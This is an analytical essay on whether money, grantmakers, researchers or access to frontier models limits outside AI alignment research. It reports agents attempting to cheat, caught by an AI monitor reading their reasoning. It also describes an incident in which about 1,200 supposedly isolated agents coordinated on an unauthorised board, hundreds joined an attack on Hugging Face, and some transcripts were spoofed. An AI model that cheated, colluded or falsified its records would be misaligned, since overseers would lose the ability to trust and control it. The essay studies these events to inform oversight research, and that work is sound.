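In many sciences, later experiments expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment can't rely on this, because a mistaken judgement that a powerful model is safe could lead a company to release it before anyone finds the mistake. Human researchers' errors of judgement carry the same danger. The argument for worrying more about agents is that they produce far more work, share the same weaknesses and may eventually use arguments that people can't follow. Irving, who leads the outside group betting most on automation, is a co-author, which also makes him one of automation's more careful critics.

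Agents can take over some of the checking. In the August study, an AI monitor read about 1,600 records of the agents' work and found attempts to cheat in 39. A person spending 15 minutes on each record would have needed 400 hours. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal its intentions. Anthropic warns that this may not be true of future models.

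Agents' judgement is also improving. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports a test based on 129 moments when a person had taken a research session in an unhelpful direction. Models said what they would have done next, and a separate model judged their answers. Anthropic's best model in November 2025 beat the person's choice 51 percent of the time, and a newer one did so 64 percent of the time in April 2026. Because all the examples were human mistakes, the test doesn't show that models choose better than people in general. It does suggest that models may learn good research judgement gradually, like other skills.

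For now, people supply most research ideas. OpenAI's researchers credited people with every central idea they named in the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. For its successor two months later, some described developing ideas in conversation with an AI assistant, though those working on safety monitoring still credited people with all of their ideas. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

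Agents may also reduce the supply of future research leads by doing the work junior researchers learn from. Resolution does not plan to hire people who still need a lot of mentoring, and it worries that this will leave them with fewer opportunities. It has asked for ideas for creating positions like university postdocs for younger researchers who have their own research plans.

How much this matters depends on how soon superintelligence arrives. Irving expects it in two to three years, but allows that it could take 10 to 20. If the shorter estimate is right, a junior who starts three years of training now may finish too late to supervise anyone, so money will do more if it goes to agents and experienced recruits than to training juniors. If the longer one is right, a field that stops training juniors will run short of people who can judge what its agents produce.

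## The case that access to frontier models and compute is the limit

An outside group with plenty of money and several senior researchers can still be unable to study the newest models, because the companies that own them decide who sees their weights, training data and unreleased versions. How much this holds back alignment research depends on how much of it needs such access. Compute is a separate problem, since anyone with a budget can rent chips.

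### What each kind of research needs

| Kind of research | What it needs | Can a grant buy it? |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | Researchers, and AI models as ordinary customers use them | Yes |
| Experiments on open-weight models | Weights that anyone can download, and rented chips | Yes |
| Work through a paid interface | A customer account and money for usage | Yes, within the company's terms |
| Study of a frontier model's internals | The weights or activations of a closed model | Only if the lab agrees |
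| Experiments on frontier training | Training data, intermediate versions and enormous amounts of compute | No |

Theoretical work is the easiest alignment research to fund because it can be done without special access to a model. For example, the paper by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues on why automated alignment research may be hard to check consists of argument.

Experiments on open-weight models need more equipment. In October 2026 Epoch AI published a study of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the model turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users had received the fixes. The study tested hacking ability rather than alignment, but an alignment experiment on GLM 5.3 would need the same weights and kind of chips.

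Anyone who can afford a paid interface can also do research through it. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, has estimated the length of the software tasks that several released Claude models can complete, an estimate that takes little more than the ability to run them. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* notes that labs obscure their models' chains of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it answers. This makes the models harder for competitors to copy, but it also hides the reasoning from safety researchers.

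METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the closest recent example of outside access to a frontier model's internals, a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR use their most capable internal models and read the raw chains of thought. An interpretability researcher would also need access to the activations inside the model, because chains of thought are part of its written output.

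Outsiders have come closest to studying frontier training in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in November 2026. METR used extensive private data to assess how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. It agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed an early-warning threshold. The review required access to data, but an experiment on how training shapes a model's goals would require Anthropic to let outsiders change the training itself.

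Outside researchers can't do the last two kinds of research without a lab's permission, however much funding they have. For example, another $10 million wouldn't let a team study the activations of the newest Claude if Anthropic refused access.

### Questions that arise inside the labs

OpenAI is right that labs are specially placed to do research on frontier models, but this is partly because the labs keep their models private. They could give up some of this advantage by sharing more.

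The best evidence that access matters comes from the attack on Hugging Face in July 2026. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI meant to keep isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unauthorised board, and that 700 of the agents took part in the attack. METR investigated at OpenAI for six days, unpaid, and found that 7 percent of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so even the agents' own records were unreliable.

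An outside group could hardly have discovered this behaviour with its own experiment, because it would have needed to run more than a thousand agents on a realistic task and to suspect in advance that they might organise themselves.

Explaining why the agents did it requires even more access. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run every model involved, try to reproduce the behaviour, read complete transcripts and interview staff. They could then look for rounds of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards) that had encouraged the behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would deal with the cause. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

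Private evidence also lets outsiders check a company's claims about its own models. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was not close to automating AI research, and relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026) found serious problems with the survey. The key question asked whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. The lowest available answer, "unlikely", covered any chance below 50 percent, so an employee who chose it might have meant 1 percent or 49 percent.

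Five employees at first gave a higher answer. Anthropic asked them to clarify, then wrote that no participant believed the model met the threshold. METR learned in private correspondence that one of the five had never directly answered the question. Readers of the public report could not have found this out.

Waiting for public access also delays outside studies. Suppose a lab uses a new model internally for two months before releasing it, and an open-weight model matches it three months after that. If an outside group then needs six months for a study, it will publish 11 months after the lab first ran the model. With access from the start, the group could publish after six. Labs release new models every few months, so the later study may describe a problem that the lab has already fixed or that has grown much worse.

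### Studying open-weight models instead

Open-weight models are not far behind closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the day a publicly available closed model first reached an open model's score on a combined benchmark. The Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, 64 days after Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same level. No better open model had appeared by 3 December, so the lag had grown to 93 days, or about three months. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind, which matters to any group whose funder or government objects to Chinese models.

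Other measures put open models further behind. Epoch AI calculates that the lag has averaged four months since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* finds, across 17 benchmarks, a lag of 4 to 6 months on public tests but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to tests they have seen, so the private results are probably a better guide to general ability. The gap may also grow. Tom's Hardware reports an estimate of nine months, because the United States has tightened its rules on renting advanced chips to Chinese companies and American labs have become better at stopping others from copying their models.

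Even so, a few months is short compared with the time it takes to fund research. The Alignment Project opened in July 2025 and announced its grants in February 2026. With a four-month lag, open models would have caught up with July's best closed models before the project chose any grantees.

Researchers who have a model's weights can also strip out its safety training, give it a hidden goal and test whether a detection method finds that goal, or measure how its activations change when it lies, none of which a customer of a closed model can do. Other groups can repeat the experiment years later on exactly the same model, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

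An open model can match a closed model's score and still behave differently, because the two may have been trained differently and make different mistakes. If a model deceives its users because of something peculiar to OpenAI's training, researchers studying Kimi may never see it. Methods may not carry over either, as Wen and colleagues found when they moved one from small models to Claude Sonnet 4.

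Questions about training are even harder to study this way. Lambert (2026), in *Open Language Models*, distinguishes open-weight models from fully open ones, whose developers also release the training data and code. A Mozilla report, covered in Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*, counted 16 notable open releases. None included the details of training data that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. Without those details, researchers can examine the finished model but cannot easily trace how training shaped it.

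The fully open models that Lambert lists, including OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, do allow that, but they cost a lot to make. TechSpot's *Nvidia partners with the National Science Foundation to accelerate AI projects* reports that the US National Science Foundation promised $75 million and Nvidia $77 million for a project led by the institute to build open models for science. The total is about four times the size of the Alignment Project. Paying for open models is one of the few ways a funder can get around the labs' refusal to open their training, though the resulting models may be well behind the frontier.

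Raschka's calculation also leaves out unreleased models. If a lab has a private model three months ahead of its public one, the best open model is six months behind the frontier. The extra lag hardly affects research on general methods, but it matters a great deal to anyone looking for the first signs of a new danger.

### Theory and public evidence

The Alignment Project funds work in computational complexity, game theory, cognitive science and cryptography. If a complexity theorist proves how a weak judge can reliably check the work of a much stronger system, the proof will still apply when labs release new models, provided those models fit its assumptions.

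Resolution's plans support this reply. It chose theory and smaller experiments instead of trying to train its own large models or making its research depend on a deal with a lab. Its founders know frontier labs well, so their choice suggests that a lot of valuable work can be done without large models or a lab's cooperation.

But theorists still depend partly on the labs. Somebody has to check whether a theorem's assumptions fit the most capable models, which outsiders can't examine. Theorists also increasingly work with AI agents. An outside mathematician can pay for the best public model, while one employed by a lab may be able to use a better model months before customers can.

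For some questions, public evidence is more useful than private documents. In May, METR agreed with Anthropic that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but thought Anthropic's evidence was too weak to establish this. METR based its own view largely on tests it had run and on months of public use without any credible report of the model automating a dangerous field of science. Evidence from public use only becomes available after release, so it can't inform the decision to release a model.

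### The terms on which labs admit outsiders

The most common form of help is free or subsidised use of public models. OpenAI and Anthropic have both offered credits to outside researchers, and UK AISI can give credits to Alignment Project grantees. Credits make research cheaper but usually give researchers no more access than a paying customer has. Lab fellowships can offer more, because some fellows join a research team for several months, but those fellows then work much like temporary employees of the lab.

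Governments get earlier access than other outsiders. UK AISI advertises "priority access to top models" to the people it hires. In 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI signed voluntary agreements to let the US government's AI testing centre test major new models before and after release. These arrangements are for the governments' own testers, and UK AISI's published list of benefits for grantees does not include early access to models.

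METR has had the most varied access of any outside group, and its terms have improved during 2026. In its first review of Anthropic's 2026 risk reports, it worked under a mutual non-disclosure agreement. As late as October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, a short review by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), relied on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have stopped its publication. The four companies in the pilot had less power. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, they could decide which private evidence METR disclosed but had no editorial control.

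| METR's work in 2026 | What METR could use | What the company could do |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot with four companies, from February | Internal models, raw chains of thought and private information | Withhold private evidence from the public report |
| Review of automated research, May | Private documents and answers to METR's questions | Redact or veto |
| Review of misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Redact or veto |
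| Team inside Anthropic, announced in October | Internal tools, and conversations with staff | Redact a few kinds of information |
| Review of automated research, November | Private version of the risk report and extensive other data | Redact private information, though METR could disclose that it had |

The biggest change is the team inside Anthropic. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and access to internal systems broadly similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without approval. Anthropic may remove only material such as customer data, legally privileged information and some details of how its models are built. METR may then say what kind of material is missing and whether it agrees with the removal.

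According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company wants to be accountable for its decisions, and although it can't publish information that would help attackers or competitors, evaluators can see that information and report their conclusions.

Few groups will get this much access. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels of access, with only METR at the top. Evaluators at the middle level receive less information but can publish freely. Those at the lowest level, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. OpenAI has promised something similar, and six companies have agreed with the White House to undergo independent evaluations.

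### Depending on a company's consent

These arrangements help outsiders judge how dangerous a company's models are. They do much less for researchers trying to invent better ways of aligning those models. METR's team can examine Anthropic's safety practices, but a university group with a new method for detecting deception can't try it on the newest Claude's activations unless Anthropic invites the group to.

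When access is by invitation, a lab can choose which outside researchers it admits. It has good reasons to prefer people it trusts with secrets, and they are likely to think about the problem much as its own staff do. Outside research is most valuable when it starts from different assumptions, so the invitations may go to the people who add least.

Anthropic says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. METR meets the first condition more easily than the second, since its team works on Anthropic's laptops in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, where inspectors work permanently inside the largest banks. But bank inspectors have a legal right to be there, whereas METR needs Anthropic's agreement.

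So far there is little sign that this has softened METR's conclusions. Anthropic could have vetoed the May review, which sharply criticised its evidence, but it neither did so nor redacted anything. However, the public sees only the reviews that companies allow, and can't tell from them how much criticism companies have blocked. METR's new right to publish without approval largely solves that problem at Anthropic, but it doesn't prevent a company from ending the arrangement after a damaging report or declining to begin one.

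A funder can try to pay labs to agree to inspections. The Survival and Flourishing Fund has announced a prize of $5 million to $20 million for frontier labs that start inspecting one another under independent supervision, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. Before a model's release, inspectors would look for security risks such as leaks or the model escaping its test environment. Jaan Tallinn will give at least $5 million, and another $5 million if other funders add $10 million.

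Even the full $20 million is tiny next to the $131 billion Anthropic holds in cash, so it would not persuade a lab that objected to inspections. The prize could still help if two labs were already willing and needed someone to pay for the supervisors, or if they wanted public credit for going first. For most closed research, public pressure and legislation are more likely than grants to change what labs allow.

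### Compute can be rented

Compute is much easier to get than access to frontier models, because there are plenty of chips to rent outside the frontier labs. However, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of an AI chip rose about 30 percent from the start of 2026 to May. A fixed grant therefore buys about 23 percent less chip time than before.

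Running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of hardware. The weights of Kimi K3, which came out in July, are about 1.56 terabytes. Running it with one widely used program takes at least eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips, and Mozilla's recommended set-up lists 64 or more. If each chip costs $5 an hour, running eight for a year would cost about $350,000, and running 64 would cost $2.8 million. But few experiments run all year, and a hundred hours would cost $4,000 to $32,000. The average Alignment Project grant of about $600,000 could cover that many times over and still pay salaries.

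Groups that can afford only one machine have to use weaker models. On the index that Mozilla used, the best open model that fits on a single server scored 10 points below the top open model, and the best that fits on a single chip scored 23 points below it. These groups are therefore well over three or four months behind the frontier, and money would shorten that lag.

Donated computing is growing quickly. In October 2026, NVIDIA pledged $250 million of computing to British researchers over five years. That is $50 million a year, more than a tenth of the middle estimate for all outside alignment funding in 2026. Most of it will go to the wider British research community, and the rest to Imperial College London and two new laboratories led by Oxford and University College London. NVIDIA will pay British cloud providers for the chips, but it has not yet settled the providers, equipment or commercial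 terms.

Nvidia's $50 million gift to one country's safety researchers would keep about 1,400 to 2,900 H100s running for a year, if each costs $2 to $4 an hour. The H100 is an older Nvidia chip that analysts use as a standard unit for comparing computing power. Split among 100 projects, that is 14 to 29 chips each, enough for serious experiments on most open-weight models. OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025, so the gift amounts to less than 0.2 percent of that supply.

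Other sources of free or public computing are not reserved for safety. The foundation of Nvidia chief executive Jensen Huang and his wife has bought $108.3 million of computing for universities and non-profits to use for science and AI research in general, according to CNA's *Nvidia CEO's foundation buys $108 million of AI computing from CoreWeave*. Britain's publicly funded Isambard-AI supercomputer, described in NVIDIA's *The AI Makers*, also serves other fields. CoinGeek reports that Nvidia pledged $30 million over two years to the pilot of a US national research resource that gives scientists computing and other AI tools. An alignment researcher who applies to schemes like these may have to compete with biologists and climate scientists.

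No grant or public cluster provides nearly enough compute for research at the scale of frontier training. Anthropic spent roughly $6 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Outside alignment researchers can spend about $430 million in all of 2026, which would last less than two weeks at that rate.

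## What happened when outside funding grew

Outside funding for AI safety rose about sixfold between 2024 and 2026, and the four answers lead to different predictions about its effects. Comparing those predictions with what happened is only a rough test, because grants take years to produce research and much else in AI changed over the same period.

### What each answer predicts

If groups were short of money, the new grants should have led to more staff and more research at roughly the old cost per researcher. If there were too few grantmakers, grants to groups that funders already knew should have grown, and some money should have gone unspent. If experienced researchers were scarce, pay should have risen and the same people should have moved between employers, while the total number of researchers grew slowly. If access to frontier models was the limit, most of the new money should have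 gone to theory and to experiments on open-weight models, which don't require a lab's permission.

A simple equation helps to separate a shortage of money from a shortage of researchers:

growth in funding = growth in the number of researchers × growth in funding per researcher

Funding per researcher includes pay, compute and anything not yet spent. If funding and the number of researchers both grow sixfold, funding per researcher stays the same, which suggests that money was the limit. If funding grows sixfold but the number of researchers grows by only 50%, funding per researcher quadruples. Some of that increase may buy useful compute, but the rest goes to higher pay or remains unspent.

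### Larger grants, and possibly fewer of them

The average grant in Coefficient Giving's main AI fund rose from about $1.7 million in 2025 to $3.2 million in 2026. The *AI safety funder bulletin* lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million for 2025, and 75 worth $240.6 million for 2026 by mid-October. If the three large grants missing from the database belong to the main fund, its 2026 average is about $6.2 million. The average in Coefficient's smaller GCR Opportunities Fund also rose, from about $2.0 million to $3.6 million.

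Larger grants could mean that grantmakers are short of staff time, but they could also mean that researchers have become more expensive. The number of grants would be better evidence, because a shortage of staff time limits that number more directly than it affects grant size.

That number is still uncertain because about $473 million of the $1 billion that Coefficient expects to commit in 2026 matches no listed or announced grant. If the remaining grants average $1.8 million, as the two funds' grants did in 2025, Coefficient's staff will have made about 350 grants by the end of the year, roughly 50% more than the 232 they made in 2025. If the remaining grants average $5.8 million, like the 2026 grants known so far, the total will be about 170, roughly a quarter fewer than in 2025.

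Coefficient Giving says its staff have encouraged groups to propose bigger plans, and it cites its recent grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI as examples. Redwood's grant is for more than $70 million over two years. A group that needed this encouragement might have had little use for more money, or it might have limited its plans to the funding it expected.

Epoch's grant allows a better comparison of funding and results. Coefficient is giving Epoch $68 million over three years, more than double what it gave over the previous four. That raises its annual funding to Epoch from less than $8.5 million to about $22.7 million, at least 2.7 times as much. Epoch is roughly tripling its capacity, so the cost per unit of capacity seems to have changed little, as we would expect if a lack of money had been limiting its growth. But Epoch mainly collects data, tests models and studies the economics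 of AI, so it can grow without finding many people able to lead alignment research.

### Staff and pay at the funded groups

Other groups have also grown quickly. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445* reported in August that Resolution was approaching 30 staff within a couple of months of its launch. BlueDot Impact's chief executive says the organization grew from 6 people to 20 in six months and will reach about 50 within a year.

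| Group | Earlier staff | Staff in 2026 | Money raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | unknown | about 35 | $71 million in six months |
| Resolution | none | almost 30 | $160 million |
| BlueDot Impact | 6 | 20 | $71 million in total |

Resolution's growth looks faster than it was because it merged with Timaeus and took on its staff. BlueDot runs courses and makes small grants, so it can recruit people who have never done research.

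METR is the clearest case of a group with more money than it could spend on hiring. Its chief executive, Beth Barnes, said it was struggling to hire enough researchers because of a lack of talent, not money, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* The $71 million METR raised in the six months to mid-August comes to about $2 million for each of its roughly 35 employees. If each employee costs $1 million a year, including compute, that money would cover the whole staff for two years.

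METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) gives a more positive account of hiring. It thanks candidates for their strong interest and describes hiring excellent researchers, some from top PhD programmes, and an experienced chief operating officer. A report that thanks donors will tend to stress good news, just as a chief executive with vacancies will tend to stress the shortage. Both accounts could be accurate if METR can find good new PhDs but not enough people to lead them.

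METR advertised pay of $158,000 to $365,000 for research scientists in 2024. By March 2026, it offered $250,000 to $450,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Research*, and in August it offered $286,000 to $503,000 for a *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution*. The midpoint of the advertised range rose by about half in roughly two years, although the three jobs differ somewhat.

The researcher answer predicts such a rise in pay, but the labs' own growth could have pushed up pay even if grants had stayed flat, because METR has to compete with them. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI's $445,000 Job Seeks 'Tasteful And Strategic' Talent to Solve AI Problems* describes an OpenAI safety post paying $295,000 to $445,000 in May. METR now pays about the same salaries, but it cannot offer shares.

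Resolution set out to raise $100 million to $150 million and got $160 million almost immediately. It plans to seek at least ten times its initial target if its early research goes well, because it expects most of its impact to come from running AI models on a very large scale. Resolution is now looking for people, but in that case it could run short of money within a few years.

### Counting researchers and organisations

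The most detailed count of the whole field was made before most of the new money arrived. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) estimates that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety, up from about 300 in 2022, and about 500 on governance, advocacy and other non-technical work, up from about 100. The technical staff worked at 67 active organisations, including safety teams at the labs. There seems to be no comparable count for 2026.

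Its author listed every organisation they could find and guessed each one's full-time headcount from its staff page, LinkedIn and publications. For earlier years, the author assumed that every organisation had always been its present size. Google DeepMind's safety team, for example, counts as 30 people in every year since the company's founding in 2010.

Counting new organisations but not hiring at existing ones understates growth. This method gives growth of 21 percent a year for technical staff and 24 percent for organisations. Comparing the 2022 and 2025 totals directly gives about 26 percent a year for technical staff, but that is probably too high, since the later count includes organisations missing from the earlier one.

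Readers thought the count of lab staff was too low. One put Google DeepMind's safety team at more than 40, and another was surprised by how few people were counted at Anthropic. The author agreed that the count could be missing people there, especially those who work on safety part-time.

Another reader noticed that each new edition raises the estimates for past years. The 2022 edition put the number of technical researchers in 2016 below 50, while the 2025 edition put it above 100. If future revisions are as large, the true total for 2025 was 50 to 100 percent higher than estimated, or about 900 to 1,200 people. The author replied that the changed assumption about past staffing explains part of the revision, so the undercount may be smaller.

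An undercount affects the growth estimate less than the total. If the number of technical researchers grew by 25 percent a year from 2024 to 2026, it rose by a factor of 1.56. If pay also rose by half everywhere, as it did at METR, the combined cost would have risen 2.4-fold. Funding rose sixfold, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 unexplained. Some of the remaining increase went to compute and field-building, and a large part is probably money that grantees will spend in later years.

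This calculation supports the view that money has grown faster than the number of people able to use it. But it combines grant-funded outside researchers with lab staff, who are not funded by grants. If outside groups grew as fast as Epoch did while the labs' safety teams grew more slowly, more of the new money paid for research staff than the calculation suggests. One reader roughly estimates, however, that the number of people making AI more capable is growing by 30 to 40 percent a year, faster than the number of safety researchers.

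### Newcomers and people already in the field

Nobody publishes how many of the new posts went to people from outside AI safety, but employers tend to favour those already in it. MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in late 2025 and found that many employers had too few senior staff to train anyone, so they hired only people who could work with little supervision. Employers put the most trust in their own experience of working with a candidate or a strong reference from a researcher they knew, and someone arriving from another science has neither.

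Money alone did not fix this. A few larger organisations had enough senior staff to grow but could not get their managers to approve more posts. MATS has an interest in the subject because it trains junior researchers and takes grants from three of the funders discussed here. However, the finding that employers want fewer of the people it trains is unlikely to help its case for more money.

Nearly all the people known to have moved were already working on safety. Resolution's seven founders, for example, all came from UK AISI and Timaeus, so their moves did not increase the number of people doing alignment research, even outside the labs. The UK AISI team had run the Alignment Project, and the team's departure may help explain why another round now looks unlikely.

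In *Reflections on AISI*, Geoffrey Irving says that he was leaving UK AISI, his favourite job so far, to return to the San Francisco Bay Area for family reasons. He would probably have left even without Coefficient's grant, but the grant affected what he could start in the Bay Area and how many former colleagues he could hire. UK AISI had to look for another research director, and Irving used his farewell to invite experienced people to apply.

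METR recruited two safety researchers from frontier labs in the late summer of 2026. Benton (2026) argues in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* that competition makes every frontier company spend too little on safety. *‘We need more time’* (The Indian Express, 2026) reports that Josh Engels left Google DeepMind and turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI because he thinks the stakes are so high. These moves added researchers to outside groups by taking them from the labs' safety teams. Neither man gave pay as his reason, though METR's salaries must have made the choice easier.

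These nine people are a biased sample, because a well-known researcher's resignation is more likely to make the news than a new graduate's first job. METR's recruits from PhD programmes may well include newcomers to the field. BlueDot also pays people to change careers, but on a small scale so far. Even if all $9.15 million of its published grants had gone to salaries of $100,000, they would have supported only about 90 people for a year. Halcyon Futures, which helps start new safety organisations, offers career changers up to $500,000, enough to attract someone senior. It says it has supported 200 career transitions, but not when they happened or whether the people stayed.

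### Where the new research money went

In 2026, Coefficient gave $240 million that was clearly for technical research. Most of it went to theory-heavy work, as the access explanation predicts. Resolution and Jacob Tsimerman's institute for mathematicians received $170 million, or about 71 percent, and Redwood received the rest. Resolution reports that two smaller theory groups, ARC and Simplex, are also expanding.

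When Irving left Google DeepMind for government in 2023, he thought most of the safety research worth doing belonged inside the labs, which had the models and the scale. He now calls that "a bad take" and blames it partly on having worked in a lab. He still thinks labs are the easiest place for work that needs large-scale training or full access to a frontier model's internals, but he thinks their safety teams pursue too narrow a range of strategies, partly because of groupthink. He does not describe theory as second best. If many researchers have come to share his views, money would have moved towards theory even if every lab had opened its models.

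METR's experience doesn't fit the access answer so well. It raised its $71 million for work that often requires lab cooperation, and its access improved during the same year. At METR, Engels plans to study how training produces misaligned behaviour, which is hard to investigate from outside. Resolution expects labs to withhold their newest models from outsiders who haven't invested heavily in security, so money may even help a group get access, though the labs would still decide who gets it.

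### What else changed between 2024 and 2026

Most of the research the new money will fund does not exist yet, because many of the largest commitments came only in the summer of 2026. Grants from 2024 and early 2025 paid for much of the outside work that appeared in 2026. A shortage of results this year would therefore be weak evidence that a lack of money was not what limited outside research.

Better AI models also make research output hard to interpret. METR estimates, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that AI capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably explains most of the speed-up. Outside groups can use many of the same models, so they might have produced more in 2026 even on their old budgets.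 MATS's interviewees found that senior engineers get much more from these tools than juniors do, because senior engineers notice when an AI's code is badly designed. If the same is true of research, the new models have made experienced people both more productive and more expensive.

UK AISI could run a better test with records it already has. It could compare the shortlisted Alignment Project teams that narrowly won a grant with those that narrowly missed one, looking at their research and staff over the next two or three years. Both groups would have had similar AI models and faced the same competition from labs. If the unsuccessful teams found other money or did the work anyway, the grants made little difference. A large gap between the groups would show how much funding can achieve when the researchers are already in place.
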